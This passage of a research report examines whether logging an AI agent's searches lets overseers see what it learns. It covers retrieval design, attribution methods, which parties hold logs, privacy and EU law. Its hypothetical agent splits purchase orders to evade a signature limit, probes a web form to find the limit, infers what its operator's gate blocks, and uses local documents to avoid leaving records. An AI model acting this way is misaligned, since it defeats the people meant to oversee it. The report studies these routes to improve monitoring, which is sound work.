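The original LMLM writes its requests in words, such as "Napoleon, birth date". KARLA's requests are even more structured, since each names a subject and one of 99 relations from a fixed list. An operator could therefore count how often a model looked up, say, people's employers, or block that relation.

Co-LMLM queries its database with numbers instead of words. When it needs a fact, software takes the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and finds the database entry whose own list of numbers is most similar. A person could not read a log of these queries.

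An operator can still read the rest of the exchange, including the text the database returns and what the model writes before and after the lookup. Each database entry is linked to its source document, and the operator could withhold chosen entries. It would be harder to tell what the model was searching for, especially when the search returned the wrong entry. In an error analysis by Feldman and colleagues, wrong retrievals caused most of the mistakes on one set of questions.

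An operator might be able to translate the numbers roughly into words. During training, the researchers paired each fact with a written question and taught the model to represent the two similarly, so software could compare a logged query with many written questions and list the closest matches. The result would be a guess at the query, and any errors in that guess would carry over to a monitor that relied on it.

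Feldman and colleagues found that their wordless queries worked better than written questions and needed less computation, because the model did not have to write anything out. Developers who care mainly about accuracy and speed therefore have a reason to choose wordless queries, which are harder to monitor.

### What stays in the weights

All these methods work best on specific facts, but someone who wants to split an order needs general knowledge as well.

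Zhao's team deliberately kept general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that people have mothers and birth dates. Their model is meant to look up only the mother's name and the date. Under the same division, a city's $10,000 signature limit would go in the database, while the general fact that cities set such limits would stay in the weights. That general fact is enough for an agent to work out that it should keep its orders small.

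A model probably needs some of this general knowledge to ask good questions. Crespin and colleagues describe retrieval and stored knowledge as "entangled" for this reason. An assistant that had never heard of approval limits could not ask for one. It would have to start with something like "how does a city buy things?" and work from there, which would at least leave a longer and more revealing trail of queries.

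Filtering could in principle remove general knowledge too, but knowledge of institutions is much harder to filter out than knowledge of biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. It does not seem to work for broad tendencies such as toxic language, where models trained on filtered text have sometimes been easier to manipulate. Knowledge of how organizations work lies somewhere in between. The rules of one city's purchasing office are precise and rare, but novels, court reports, news stories and office emails all show people asking a superior for permission to spend money. Even the materials assistant's chemistry papers mention funders, suppliers and regulators.

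A word list for filtering out knowledge of institutions would have to include "approve", "budget", "manager" and "contract", and it would flag far more than 8% of documents. A classifier that reads each word in context would do better, but even in medicine, the labels from Rathi and Radford's best classifier differed from their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, filtering quickly became less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this did some harm to everything else the model learned. All the experiments described here filtered medicine or biology, so it is not yet known how much else a model would lose along with its knowledge of institutions.

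Models can also infer information that a filter removed from their training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models on scattered clues about something that no single clue identified. The models worked out what it was and used that knowledge in new tasks. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about invented chatbots and later inferred from sample replies which chatbot had written them. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability, and GPT-4o did not show it for every behavior tested.

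The difference between the two models is a reason to be cautious about filtering experiments, which have so far used models with at most 7 billion parameters. A larger model might reconstruct much more from the same filtered text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* adds that such inference happens inside the model, where it is far harder to detect than reasoning about text in the context window.

A model cannot reconstruct arbitrary details, such as the exact signature limit, the name of the official who approves bridge repairs or this year's form. It therefore seems realistic to build a model that must look up such details about an institution, but much less realistic to build a capable one that must look up how institutions work.

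### Marking knowledge instead of removing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that developers should not try to keep models ignorant of hazardous material, because a model needs to know the material to recognize it and refuse precisely. They trained existing models further on biology texts in which a special token preceded each hazardous sentence. Then they taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and to refuse them when it was absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the token to the public, so the model refuses users' hazardous questions.

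On a model with 14 billion parameters, this cut accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the score on general and biological knowledge fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model to refuse cut the hazardous score further, to 1.9%, but lowered the other score to 47.9% because the model refused many harmless questions. Users who guessed the token and typed it themselves gained nothing.

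To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, although the correlation was moderate.

This seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, whose most heavily filtered model learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one, but that model only had to separate medicine from everything else. Lee's team wanted to separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology, and filtered models have difficulty with that kind of distinction. Filtering may suit a developer whose model can do without knowledge of a whole field, while marking may suit one who needs the model to work within that field.

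For monitoring, though, marking doesn't achieve what filtering was meant to, because the knowledge stays in the weights and only the model's answers are controlled. Lee and colleagues tested answers to questions, which is the right test for a chatbot, but an agent that refuses to explain how to split a purchase order might still know how to do it.

Marking also depends on the company keeping the weights private, as Lee and colleagues assume. Anyone who obtained a marked model's weights would also have the hazardous knowledge, whereas someone with a filtered model would still have to find the missing material and train the model on it. That would be harder for biological threats, where good training material is scarce and expensive, than for city purchasing, where the manuals are free.

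## What does a retrieval log show, and what does it miss?

Suppose the materials-design assistant has to look up every detail of the city's purchasing rules, and software logs each search. The log helps only if someone can tell from it what the assistant learned or was trying to learn. Whether the log meets this legibility condition depends first on how much the operator records.

### One session at three levels of detail

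The table shows an invented log of the three purchasing searches. The simplest log would contain only the first column. A more detailed one would add the query text, and the most detailed would also keep what each search returned.

| Fact of the call | Query text | Returned content (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14, web search, succeeded | how does the city buy goods | Departments order small items directly and put large contracts out to tender. |
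| 10:02:41, web search, succeeded | who approves bridge maintenance purchases | The head of the bridges office approves orders on the standard form. |
| 10:03:05, web search, succeeded | city purchasing second signature threshold | Orders above $10,000 need a second signature. Orders to one supplier within 30 days count as a single order. |

An investigator could conclude from the first column that the assistant ran three successful searches in under a minute. Other records might show that an order went out soon afterward, but the investigator could not tell from the column that the searches were about purchasing.

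A bare log reveals more if it includes the addresses of the sites an agent visits. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues studied what an internet provider could infer from those addresses and the times of the visits in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025). By their own measure, they recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. But their agents visited 70 to 140 domains, which gives an observer far more information than three searches would.

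The query text shows what the assistant asked about and in what order. An investigator could see it move from general procedure to one official, and then to the limit on that official's authority. This might justify a closer look, although an honest supplier's assistant could send the same queries. The investigator still would not know whether the searches found anything.

The returned content shows what information was available to the assistant, including information it didn't search for. The third result contained a rule against splitting orders. Under this rule, five orders of $8,000 to one supplier in the same month would count as $40,000, so someone trying to avoid the second signature would have to spread them over several months or suppliers. An investigator who had only the queries would miss this rule, and might find a different page at the same address a year later.

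Fuller logs intrude more on users' privacy. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) warns that complete traces of an agent's work can contain users' own writing, commands and login credentials, and recommends redacting the traces and limiting how long they are kept.

### Recording the agent as well as its searches

None of the three columns explains why the assistant wanted the information. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a logging framework that might. It records an agent on three "surfaces":

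- **Operational:** the functions the agent runs, with their inputs, results and timing.
- **Cognitive:** prompts, replies, and any plans or reasoning the model writes down.
- **Contextual:** exchanges with the agent's environment, such as websites, databases and files.

The framework collects the operational records by wrapping each of the agent's functions in a small piece of code that makes one entry when the function starts and another when it finishes or fails. Every entry has a timestamp and an identifier that links it to the rest of the same chain of work. An investigator could therefore trace an order back to the search that preceded it, and then to the plan that led to the search. A plan to keep every order below the limit would distinguish the order-splitter from the honest supplier.

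The framework mostly stores summaries of inputs and results, so an operator who wanted the full text of pages would have to save it themselves. AlSayyad and colleagues describe a design but report no measurements, so it is unclear how much the logging would slow an agent or how often it would help an investigator reach the right conclusion.

In other designs, the model must account for its searches. The agent in *CITECHOICE* (2026) must give a reason for each query and finish by listing the sources it used. These statements are useful leads, but they are the model's own reports. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) cites several studies in which models' written rationales did not necessarily reflect how they reached their decisions. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) cites earlier research which found that the reasoning of two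 search agents did not always match their searches or the information they retrieved.

### Fourteen million searches, as the search service saw them

A search service usually has much less than this. The best evidence on what it can learn comes from *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 14.44 million requests to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service for AI agents. The requests came from 558 internet addresses in 25 countries between June and December 2025.

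Each entry contained a serial number, the sender's internet address, the query, the number of documents requested, a setting for how hard to search, the collection searched and the time. This corresponds to the middle level of the purchasing log. The service did not store the documents it returned, so the researchers reran the queries to reconstruct the results. This worked because the service searches fixed snapshots of the web, whereas results from the live web might have changed.

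The log did not record which queries belonged to the same task. Agents often send several queries at once, so grouping them by time alone would not work well. Ning and colleagues had a language model judge whether the queries in each of about 200,000 pairs belonged to the same research task, then trained a small classifier on its answers. The classifier agreed with the language model on about 94% of pairs not used in training. The researchers then added each query to the best-matching recent session from the same internet address, or started a new session if none matched well enough or if more than ten minutes had passed.

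The result was 3.97 million sessions. Almost half contained a single query, and of the rest, 90% had ten queries or fewer. In a session, 56% of queries came within ten seconds of the previous one and 89% within a minute.

These sessions are estimates. A manual check of 100 found them generally coherent, but the method would miss some patterns that matter for safety. If the assistant asked its three purchasing questions an hour apart, the ten-minute rule would put them in three separate sessions.

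The researchers also tested whether agents' queries drew on documents they had already retrieved. For each query after the first, they calculated what share of the words not in the previous query had appeared in documents returned earlier in the session. For example, one agent in the log searched for "Recent climate data Durban" and then "Average temperature in Durban 2025". If the earlier documents contained "average" and "temperature" but not "2025", the share would be two-thirds.

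The average was 54%. It includes near-duplicate queries, for which the share was only 21%, partly because a query with no new words counted as zero. Without them, the average works out at about 70%. When an agent narrowed its search by adding detail, the average was 78%.

Agents' later queries often contain words from earlier results, as one would expect if they learn as they go. But a set of web pages contains so many words that some matches will be coincidences, and the model may have known a word already. Ning and colleagues therefore say that a match does not show that the document caused the new query. The measure also misses cases where an agent reads a passage and puts the idea into its own words.

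They could not resolve this because the service received only the requests. It had no information about which model had sent a query, what the user had asked for, what the model kept in memory, how the harness presented the results, which parts of them the model attended to, or whether the task succeeded.

Someone who has the user's prompt as well as the log can learn more. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) checked whether each word of an agent's query could be traced to the prompt, an earlier query or a retrieved document, and attributed the rest to the model's own knowledge. When they made the prompts vaguer, the share of untraced words usually rose, which suggests that the agents filled the gaps from memory. A search service without the prompt could not have made this comparison, because it could not tell whether a word came from the user or from the model's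 memory.

Researchers who run the agents themselves can record queries, retrieved documents and the reasoning between searches together. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) presents a dataset that combines all three.

### Requested, delivered, used, remembered

An investigator who treats a log entry as proof that the agent knew something is making four claims: that the agent requested the material, that the material reached the model, that the model used it, and that the model still had it later.

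A logged query is good evidence of a request but weaker evidence of what the model received, because the harness may shorten the results or drop some before the model sees them. The best record of what the model received is therefore a copy of the text as it enters the context window.

A citation in the finished answer is a poor substitute for a retrieval log. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 10.7% of the web addresses cited by two deep research agents, which run many searches to write long reports, were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search.

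Showing that a model used a document is much harder than showing that it received one. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the document also helped cause the model to make it. A model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that happens to support the answer. The researchers call this post-rationalization, and the answer looks exactly the same as one the model took from the page.

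Researchers tested whether a model's citations show where its answer came from. They gave Command R+, a model built to answer from documents, a set of real user questions with five retrieved passages for each. They then copied a few words from its answer into a passage that did not support the answer, and asked again. If the model now cited that passage, it was probably just matching words. It cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when it had already cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage came from a random document.

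Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In that control, when the model had already cited a passage for something else, it cited the passage again every time, so simply counting these repeat citations is misleading.

In their main test, the researchers copied words from the model's answer into a relevant passage it had not cited. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After four words of the answer were added to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from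 the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

These rates measure how easily a planted phrase can change which document a model cites, not what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful, since the model may well have used the Ledger article the first time. But an investigator who relied on the second citation would have blamed the wrong document.

Another option is to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple factual questions with a document in view, then say whether they had used the document or their own knowledge. In the main experiment, swapping or removing the document after the answer never changed this report. The researchers then took the internal state stored while the model processed the question and produced its answer, and replaced it with the state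 from another run with the same wording but a different document. The report now matched the other run in every case they counted.

Such reports therefore depend on some trace left by the process of answering, but they could still be wrong. A model given a page about Paris may report the page as its source even though it would have answered "Paris" without it, and the experiments do not distinguish between having a document available and using it.

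Someone with access to a model's internal activity can look there for other signals. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared this activity with and without a document in view, and used the difference to predict whether the document had been in the training data. Across nine models, their predictions scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that used only the predictability of the document's text scored 0.60 at best. But a model trained on a page may still read that page when it answers, so the method cannot establish the source of a single answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for the source more directly. It uses examples that force a model to rely on either a document or its memory, so that researchers can train detectors on cases where they know the source.

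For now, an investigator can treat the text delivered to the agent as an upper limit on what it learned from its searches, without knowing how much of the text it used.

A search log doesn't show whether the agent still has the retrieved material later. That depends on whether the harness removes it from the context window to save space and whether the agent saves notes, neither of which the log records. An operator would also have to record what the agent writes to files and databases, as the contextual part of AgentTrace does.

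### What an agent learns without searching

Even a complete search log omits information that reaches the agent by other routes, such as a manual pasted into the prompt or an email in which a city official explains that larger orders go to a deputy director. If the agent has a tool for reading email, a full log of its tool calls would include that email, but a log of web searches would not.

The agent can also learn rules by acting and observing the response. Suppose it submits an order for $12,000 and the city's web form returns the error "Orders above $10,000 need a second approver." The agent now knows the exact limit, but the only request in the record is a purchase order.

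A less helpful form would still reveal the limit. If it accepted or rejected each amount without explanation, and the limit was one of 16 equally likely round figures, the agent could test an amount in the middle of the range. Either response would rule out half of the possibilities:

16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

Four attempts would be enough. If the form checks the amount before anyone places an order, these attempts cost nothing.

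An agent can learn as much from approvals as from refusals. An official who approves an $8,000 order within minutes but takes three days to approve one for $12,000 has probably passed the second order to someone else. Likewise, if the operator's gate blocks questions about signature limits but allows questions about office hours, the agent can infer something about what the operator considers suspicious.

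A broader log would capture many of these exchanges. AgentTrace, for example, records errors. But if a refusal arrived as an ordinary web page or email, AgentTrace would record the call as successful, and an investigator would have to recognize that the agent had learned a rule from the refusal. To reconstruct what the agent knew about purchasing, the investigator would need to read its orders and correspondence as well as its searches.

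### Recall leaves some traces too

A developer who kept the training data can search it for where the model might have learned something, so the contrast between knowledge fetched at runtime and knowledge recalled from training is not absolute.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool searches for passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and displays the documents that contain them. One model's training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The researchers sorted the text in advance, somewhat like the index of a book, so the tool takes only about four and a half seconds to trace an answer of average length.

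A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the answer. OLMoTrace also misses facts that a model expresses in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) gives an example from computer code. When the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that occur in many documents.

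Influence functions address causation more directly by estimating how an answer would have changed if the model had trained without a particular document. Roughly, they compare the change to the weights that would make the answer more likely with the change that comes from training on the document. If the changes point in the same direction, the document gets a high score.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these scores pick out the right text. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the models trained with those sentences had learned, they examined the ten training sentences with the highest scores. With the best method, only 35% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact for models trained on one collection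 of texts, and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia.

Removing the supporting sentences also reduced accuracy surprisingly little, from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts that Wikipedia covered. Some of the remaining correct answers may have been guesses or inferences from related facts. But if a model can still answer without the sentences that state a fact, there may be no single source for an investigator to find.

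Tracing a fact to the documents that taught it to a model is harder when many documents state it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had supplied each one. A method called TRAK found the source about 90% of the time when one document stated the fact, but found fewer than 10% of the sources when 50 documents did.

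The researchers traced part of the problem to words that the model had learned too well. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the usual measure of training error produces a signal for that word that is 1 − *p* times the signal from a measure based on the odds. At 99% confidence, the signal is a hundredth as large, even if the word is the fact an investigator wants to trace. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when the researchers used the odds-based measure and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. These results come from facts taught in a short round of extra training, and tracing a fact through trillions of tokens could be much harder.

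In the purchasing example, tracing would therefore work best where it is least needed. A developer might find the documents that state one city's exact signature limit, because there are probably only a few. But thousands of documents contain the general idea that large purchases need extra approval, and it may be impossible to tell which of them the model learned it from.

A log entry takes far fewer computing resources than any of these methods. The full text of a million-token session takes up about 4 megabytes, whereas OLMoTrace's index takes up 40 terabytes of disk, ten million times as much, although one index serves every answer the model gives. Influence functions need far more computation. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments, all on small models, would take about 730 hours on a graphics processor. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time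 Inference* (2025) argues that most such methods need too much computation to run on every question users ask a large model, and proposes one that needs only two ordinary runs of the model per question.

The log entry is also more reliable, at least about the request, because it records the request as it happens, whereas the tracing methods infer a cause afterward.

The retrieval log and the training data can support each other, however. Suppose the assistant keeps every order just under $10,000, and its log contains no search about signature limits. If the developer finds the city's limit in the training data, recall is a plausible explanation. If a thorough search finds nothing, the assistant may have guessed a round number or learned the limit through a channel that nobody recorded.

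## Who can keep the log, and what stands in the way?

The passage condition requires that an agent's requests go through an interface that someone controls. If the materials-design assistant searches for "city purchasing second signature threshold", for example, several companies may handle the query, and each sees a different part of it.

### One search, five parties

| Party | What it can see | What it can limit or refuse |
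|---|---|---|
| Operator, who runs the harness | The user's task, the model's replies and whatever the provider reports about the search | The search tool or chosen websites; single queries only if its own harness runs the search |
| Gateway, if the operator uses one | Traffic between the operator and the model provider | Whole requests to the model |
| Model provider | The prompt, query, results and reply, for all its customers | Any search or any customer |
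| Search service | The query, its time, and the account or address that sent it | Any query or customer, and which pages it returns |
| Website | A visit to the page, if one takes place | The visit, or free access |

The operator's control depends mostly on who runs the search. An operator that runs searches through its own harness can check each query before sending it. If the model provider runs the search, the operator usually learns of the query only when the reply comes back, so it has to set its rules in advance. OpenAI, for example, lets developers list up to 100 allowed or blocked websites, or restrict the model to stored copies of pages. Developers can also get the address of every page the model consulted, but the record of a search does not always include the query.

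Some cloud services record even less. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not log web searches, including refused ones, by default. According to AWS's *Monitor Web Search*, customers who turn logging on, at extra cost, learn who searched, when and from which account. The log never includes the query, the addresses or the results, like the barest version of the purchasing log in the previous section. Amazon's separate gateway for connecting agents to tools also redacts the contents of requests and responses from its log, according to AWS's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*. An operator who wants the text has to save it with other software.

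A gateway passes traffic between an operator and one or more model providers. The internet company Cloudflare sells one that adds logging, rate limits and content checks, but the search still runs at the provider. Cloudflare's *Web Search* explains that what the gateway can record therefore varies by provider. Anthropic's models return each search and its results as separate, labeled parts of the response. Alibaba's Qwen models don't, because Alibaba adds the fetched text straight to the prompt. The gateway's log would then show an unusually large number of input tokens, but not what the assistant had read.

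The search service receives the query but may know little about who sent it. Tinfoil, a company that runs models inside sealed-off hardware, sends all its users' searches to the search company Exa under one shared key. Tinfoil says that it cannot read the queries and that Exa sees only a single address and stores nothing. If the system works as described, neither company has a record that links a query to a user.

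Different rules may also apply to the query once it leaves the model provider. When a company uses web search through Microsoft's Azure cloud, the query goes to Bing, and Microsoft warns that its usual data-protection agreement does not cover data sent to Bing.

If the search service returns a stored copy of the purchasing page, the request never reaches the city's website, so the city can't record or refuse it.

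If the assistant does visit, the site may be able to recognize it. Cloudflare handles traffic for nearly 20% of the web, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, and lets site owners set separate rules for search engines, AI agents and bots that collect training data. Sites that join Cloudflare from September 15, 2026 block agents by default on pages with advertisements, according to the company's *Your site, your rules* (2026). A city's purchasing page probably has no advertisements, so the assistant would get through unless the city had changed the setting.

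Sites may soon charge agents as well. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) describes a test in which AI crawlers pay for pages and prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. In August 2026 the company announced wallets that would let agents pay for what they access, with spending caps and lists of approved sellers. Nobody could put money in them or spend it yet, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. A website can learn from a signature who operates a bot, but not why the bot is fetching the page or what it has requested from other sites.

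Which of these records matters depends on whom the investigator suspects. If the assistant splits orders against its operator's wishes, the operator's log is the best evidence. If the operator wants the orders split, it can switch that log off, leaving the investigator to rely on outside companies that may have stored very little.

### Does search resemble computing hardware?

The best-known argument for a chokepoint in AI concerns advanced chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can use chips to govern AI because chips are detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated in supply. They are detectable because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in a building that uses as much power as a small city. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and anyone can count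 chips and measure their speed. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML can build.

The companies that handle a search can detect it easily, but it is hard for anyone else to detect. A satellite can photograph a data center, whereas a search is a short encrypted message among billions. It is also hard to tell agents from people. Cloudflare estimates that automated systems now send 57.5% of all web requests, and signatures identify only the systems whose operators choose to sign.

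Search companies can and do exclude customers. On August 11, 2025, Microsoft closed the Bing search APIs that let other companies' software use Bing's results, and directed customers to a service for AI agents in its own cloud. Kagi, a subscription search engine, says it tried to license results from Google and Bing but couldn't get terms it could use.

Keeping an agent from the knowledge itself is much harder. Any number of people can copy a published page at almost no cost, even after its owner takes it down, whereas a chip busy with one job can't do another. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of computing power as high and that of data as medium. If the city publishes its purchasing rules for suppliers, it can't keep the suppliers' agents from reading them.

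Searches are easy to count because providers bill for them, but their number is a poor measure of risk. Three searches could return three weather forecasts, or everything someone needs to split an order. Training compute, by contrast, is at least a rough guide to what a general-purpose model can do.

The supply of search indexes looks concentrated at first. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2025), heard widespread concerns that Google's index of billions of websites is extremely hard to replicate. The CMA says Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, and SEOJuice cites a June 2026 count that puts its worldwide share at 91%. Apart from Google, SEOJuice lists only five significant search engines with full indexes of their own: Bing, Brave, Mojeek, Yandex and Baidu.

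But these shares mostly measure people typing into search boxes. Kagi states that Google offers no public search API, so developers of agents often have to use another provider. Brave (2026) advertises its own search API as the only reliable and independent one from a large Western index, but this claim warrants caution because Brave sells the product.

New suppliers can also enter this market far more easily than the market for advanced chips. The ASML machines used to make those chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The investment firm a16z describes two companies, Exa and Parallel, that have built indexes for AI agents. Exa used 144 high-end Nvidia chips, plus the equipment to collect and store pages. Sastry and colleagues mention a single AI supercomputer with 20,000 comparable chips.

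An agent may not even need an index. If it can guess the address of the city's website, it can go there directly and follow the links to the purchasing page.

Like the chip industry, search has a few large suppliers who can cut off customers, but an agent that loses one source of public facts can usually find another. A rule on the big search companies would probably catch careless users but miss determined ones.

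### A downloaded model and a folder of documents

If someone downloads a model, runs it on their own computer and gives it a folder of documents to search, there are no outside records because no provider, gateway or search service is involved. Sastry and colleagues explain that the authorities would struggle to find such a user because running one copy of a model takes relatively little computing power, copies are easy to share, and thieves or spies could steal even a model whose developer never published its weights.

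The documents take up little space. At six bytes a word, the 20.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and English textbooks come to about 120 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The city's purchasing manual might take up one megabyte.

Outsiders can still record the download. The city's server might show that someone fetched the manual in March, but nobody outside would know that an agent searched the copy in June, or what it was looking for. Someone who copied the city's entire website would reveal even less, because the server's log wouldn't show that they wanted the purchasing rules.

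If the user rents computing power instead of owning it, the cloud company knows how much they use. It would have difficulty finding out what they use it for, because the chips only process a stream of very low-level instructions.

The agent becomes visible again when it needs something that is not in the folder, such as this year's signature limit, or when it acts on what it has learned by sending an email or placing an order. A local collection therefore works best for hiding the study of stable, general material, because facts that change often still require outside requests.

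### The case against keeping detailed logs

People search for things they have told nobody. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches, made by about 650,000 of its customers over three months, for researchers to use. AOL had replaced the customers' names with numbers. Within days, reporters at *The New York Times* identified customer 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, partly from her searches for local landscapers and for people who shared her surname.

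An agent's log could reveal even more, because an agent may send dozens of queries for a single task. A full log is also a valuable target for thieves, because it may contain private text and passwords.

Courts can also demand stored records. In May 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. That obligation ended in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of them were relevant to the case, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

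If a search company records no queries, nobody can subpoena or steal them, as the privacy site Techlore points out. Many businesses get the same protection through zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts or replies after processing them. OpenAI offers it to approved business customers, and You.com offers it for its search service, as *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* describes.

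In 2026 this demand conflicted directly with safety monitoring. From June 9, Anthropic required business customers using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

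In August 2026, OpenAI announced a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's servers or under encryption keys that only the customer has. OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of any alert, but not the conversation text.

Anthropic then announced a similar system. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that checking each interaction separately and deleting it immediately is not enough. Yet until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models under the 30-day rule, says that this arrangement is temporary, that Anthropic can withdraw it, and that real-time checks still apply. Still, Anthropic considered stored logs essential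 and gave some of them up within months, which suggests that commercial pressure is a serious obstacle to keeping them.

### What the compromises cost an investigator

Each way of making logs less intrusive removes something that an investigator might need.

**Short retention** works against fast attacks but can miss slow ones. If an attacker tries hundreds of versions of a blocked prompt in one afternoon, a 30-day log will still hold the attempts. But an order-splitter getting around the city's 30-day rule would have to spread five orders to the same supplier over at least four months. By the second order, the provider would already have deleted their search for the signature limit, unless its software had flagged it.

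**Restricted access** keeps staff from reading users' conversations out of curiosity. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the stored conversations. Only a few approved reviewers can open them, for example when software has flagged something, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. However, this means that reviewers mostly read only conversations that software has already flagged, and three routine questions about purchasing would probably not be flagged.

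The newer systems restrict access further. Under Anthropic's, alerts go to the customer's own staff, who are well placed to deal with a stolen password or a dishonest employee. But if the company's managers are behind the misuse, the alerts go to the people responsible for it. OpenAI can act on an account after an alert, but it needs the customer's cooperation to read the evidence. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and says its staff may then review flagged content. That review can cover only what the customer does after the withdrawal, because OpenAI cannot recover text it never stored.

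**Aggregate analysis** keeps totals, such as the number of purchasing queries each week, instead of individual records. Totals could show that agents in general had begun asking about signature limits, which might be an early sign of a new kind of fraud. But they could not connect three particular questions to one order.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and operating critical infrastructure. The logs must help people identify when a system may pose a risk and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require both the system's provider and the organization that uses it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

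These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law covers, such as toys and medical devices.

The Act does not mention web searches or tool calls in these articles. It specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. That log must include the time of each use, the database checked, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, so it is effectively a log of one narrow kind of retrieval.

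For other high-risk systems, the logging duty probably covers retrieval when the results could affect a risky decision, for example when hiring software looks up applicants online. But Article 12 does not clearly require anyone to keep the query or the returned page, so a company might argue that a bare record of each search is enough. A company that uses a high-risk system would still have to keep whatever logs it controls, even if it has a zero-retention contract with a model provider.

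The materials-design assistant would most likely fall outside the high-risk category, since helping a city choose and buy sealant is not a listed use. If the duty did apply and the log included queries, six months of records would still include the search about the signature limit when the fifth order went out.

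## Can monitoring of queries catch a dangerous line of inquiry in time?

Even a complete log prevents nothing until somebody reads it. Query monitoring therefore has to meet the legibility and response conditions at the same time. This is hard because a session becomes easier to interpret as it goes on, but by then the agent has learned more.

### From single queries to a decision

The monitor is usually another language model with written instructions. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how to detect agents that secretly pursue their own goals, GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about equally well as monitors with a variety of basic prompts. The choice among leading models may therefore matter less than what the monitor can read and what threshold the operator sets for an alert.

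A full system works in five steps:

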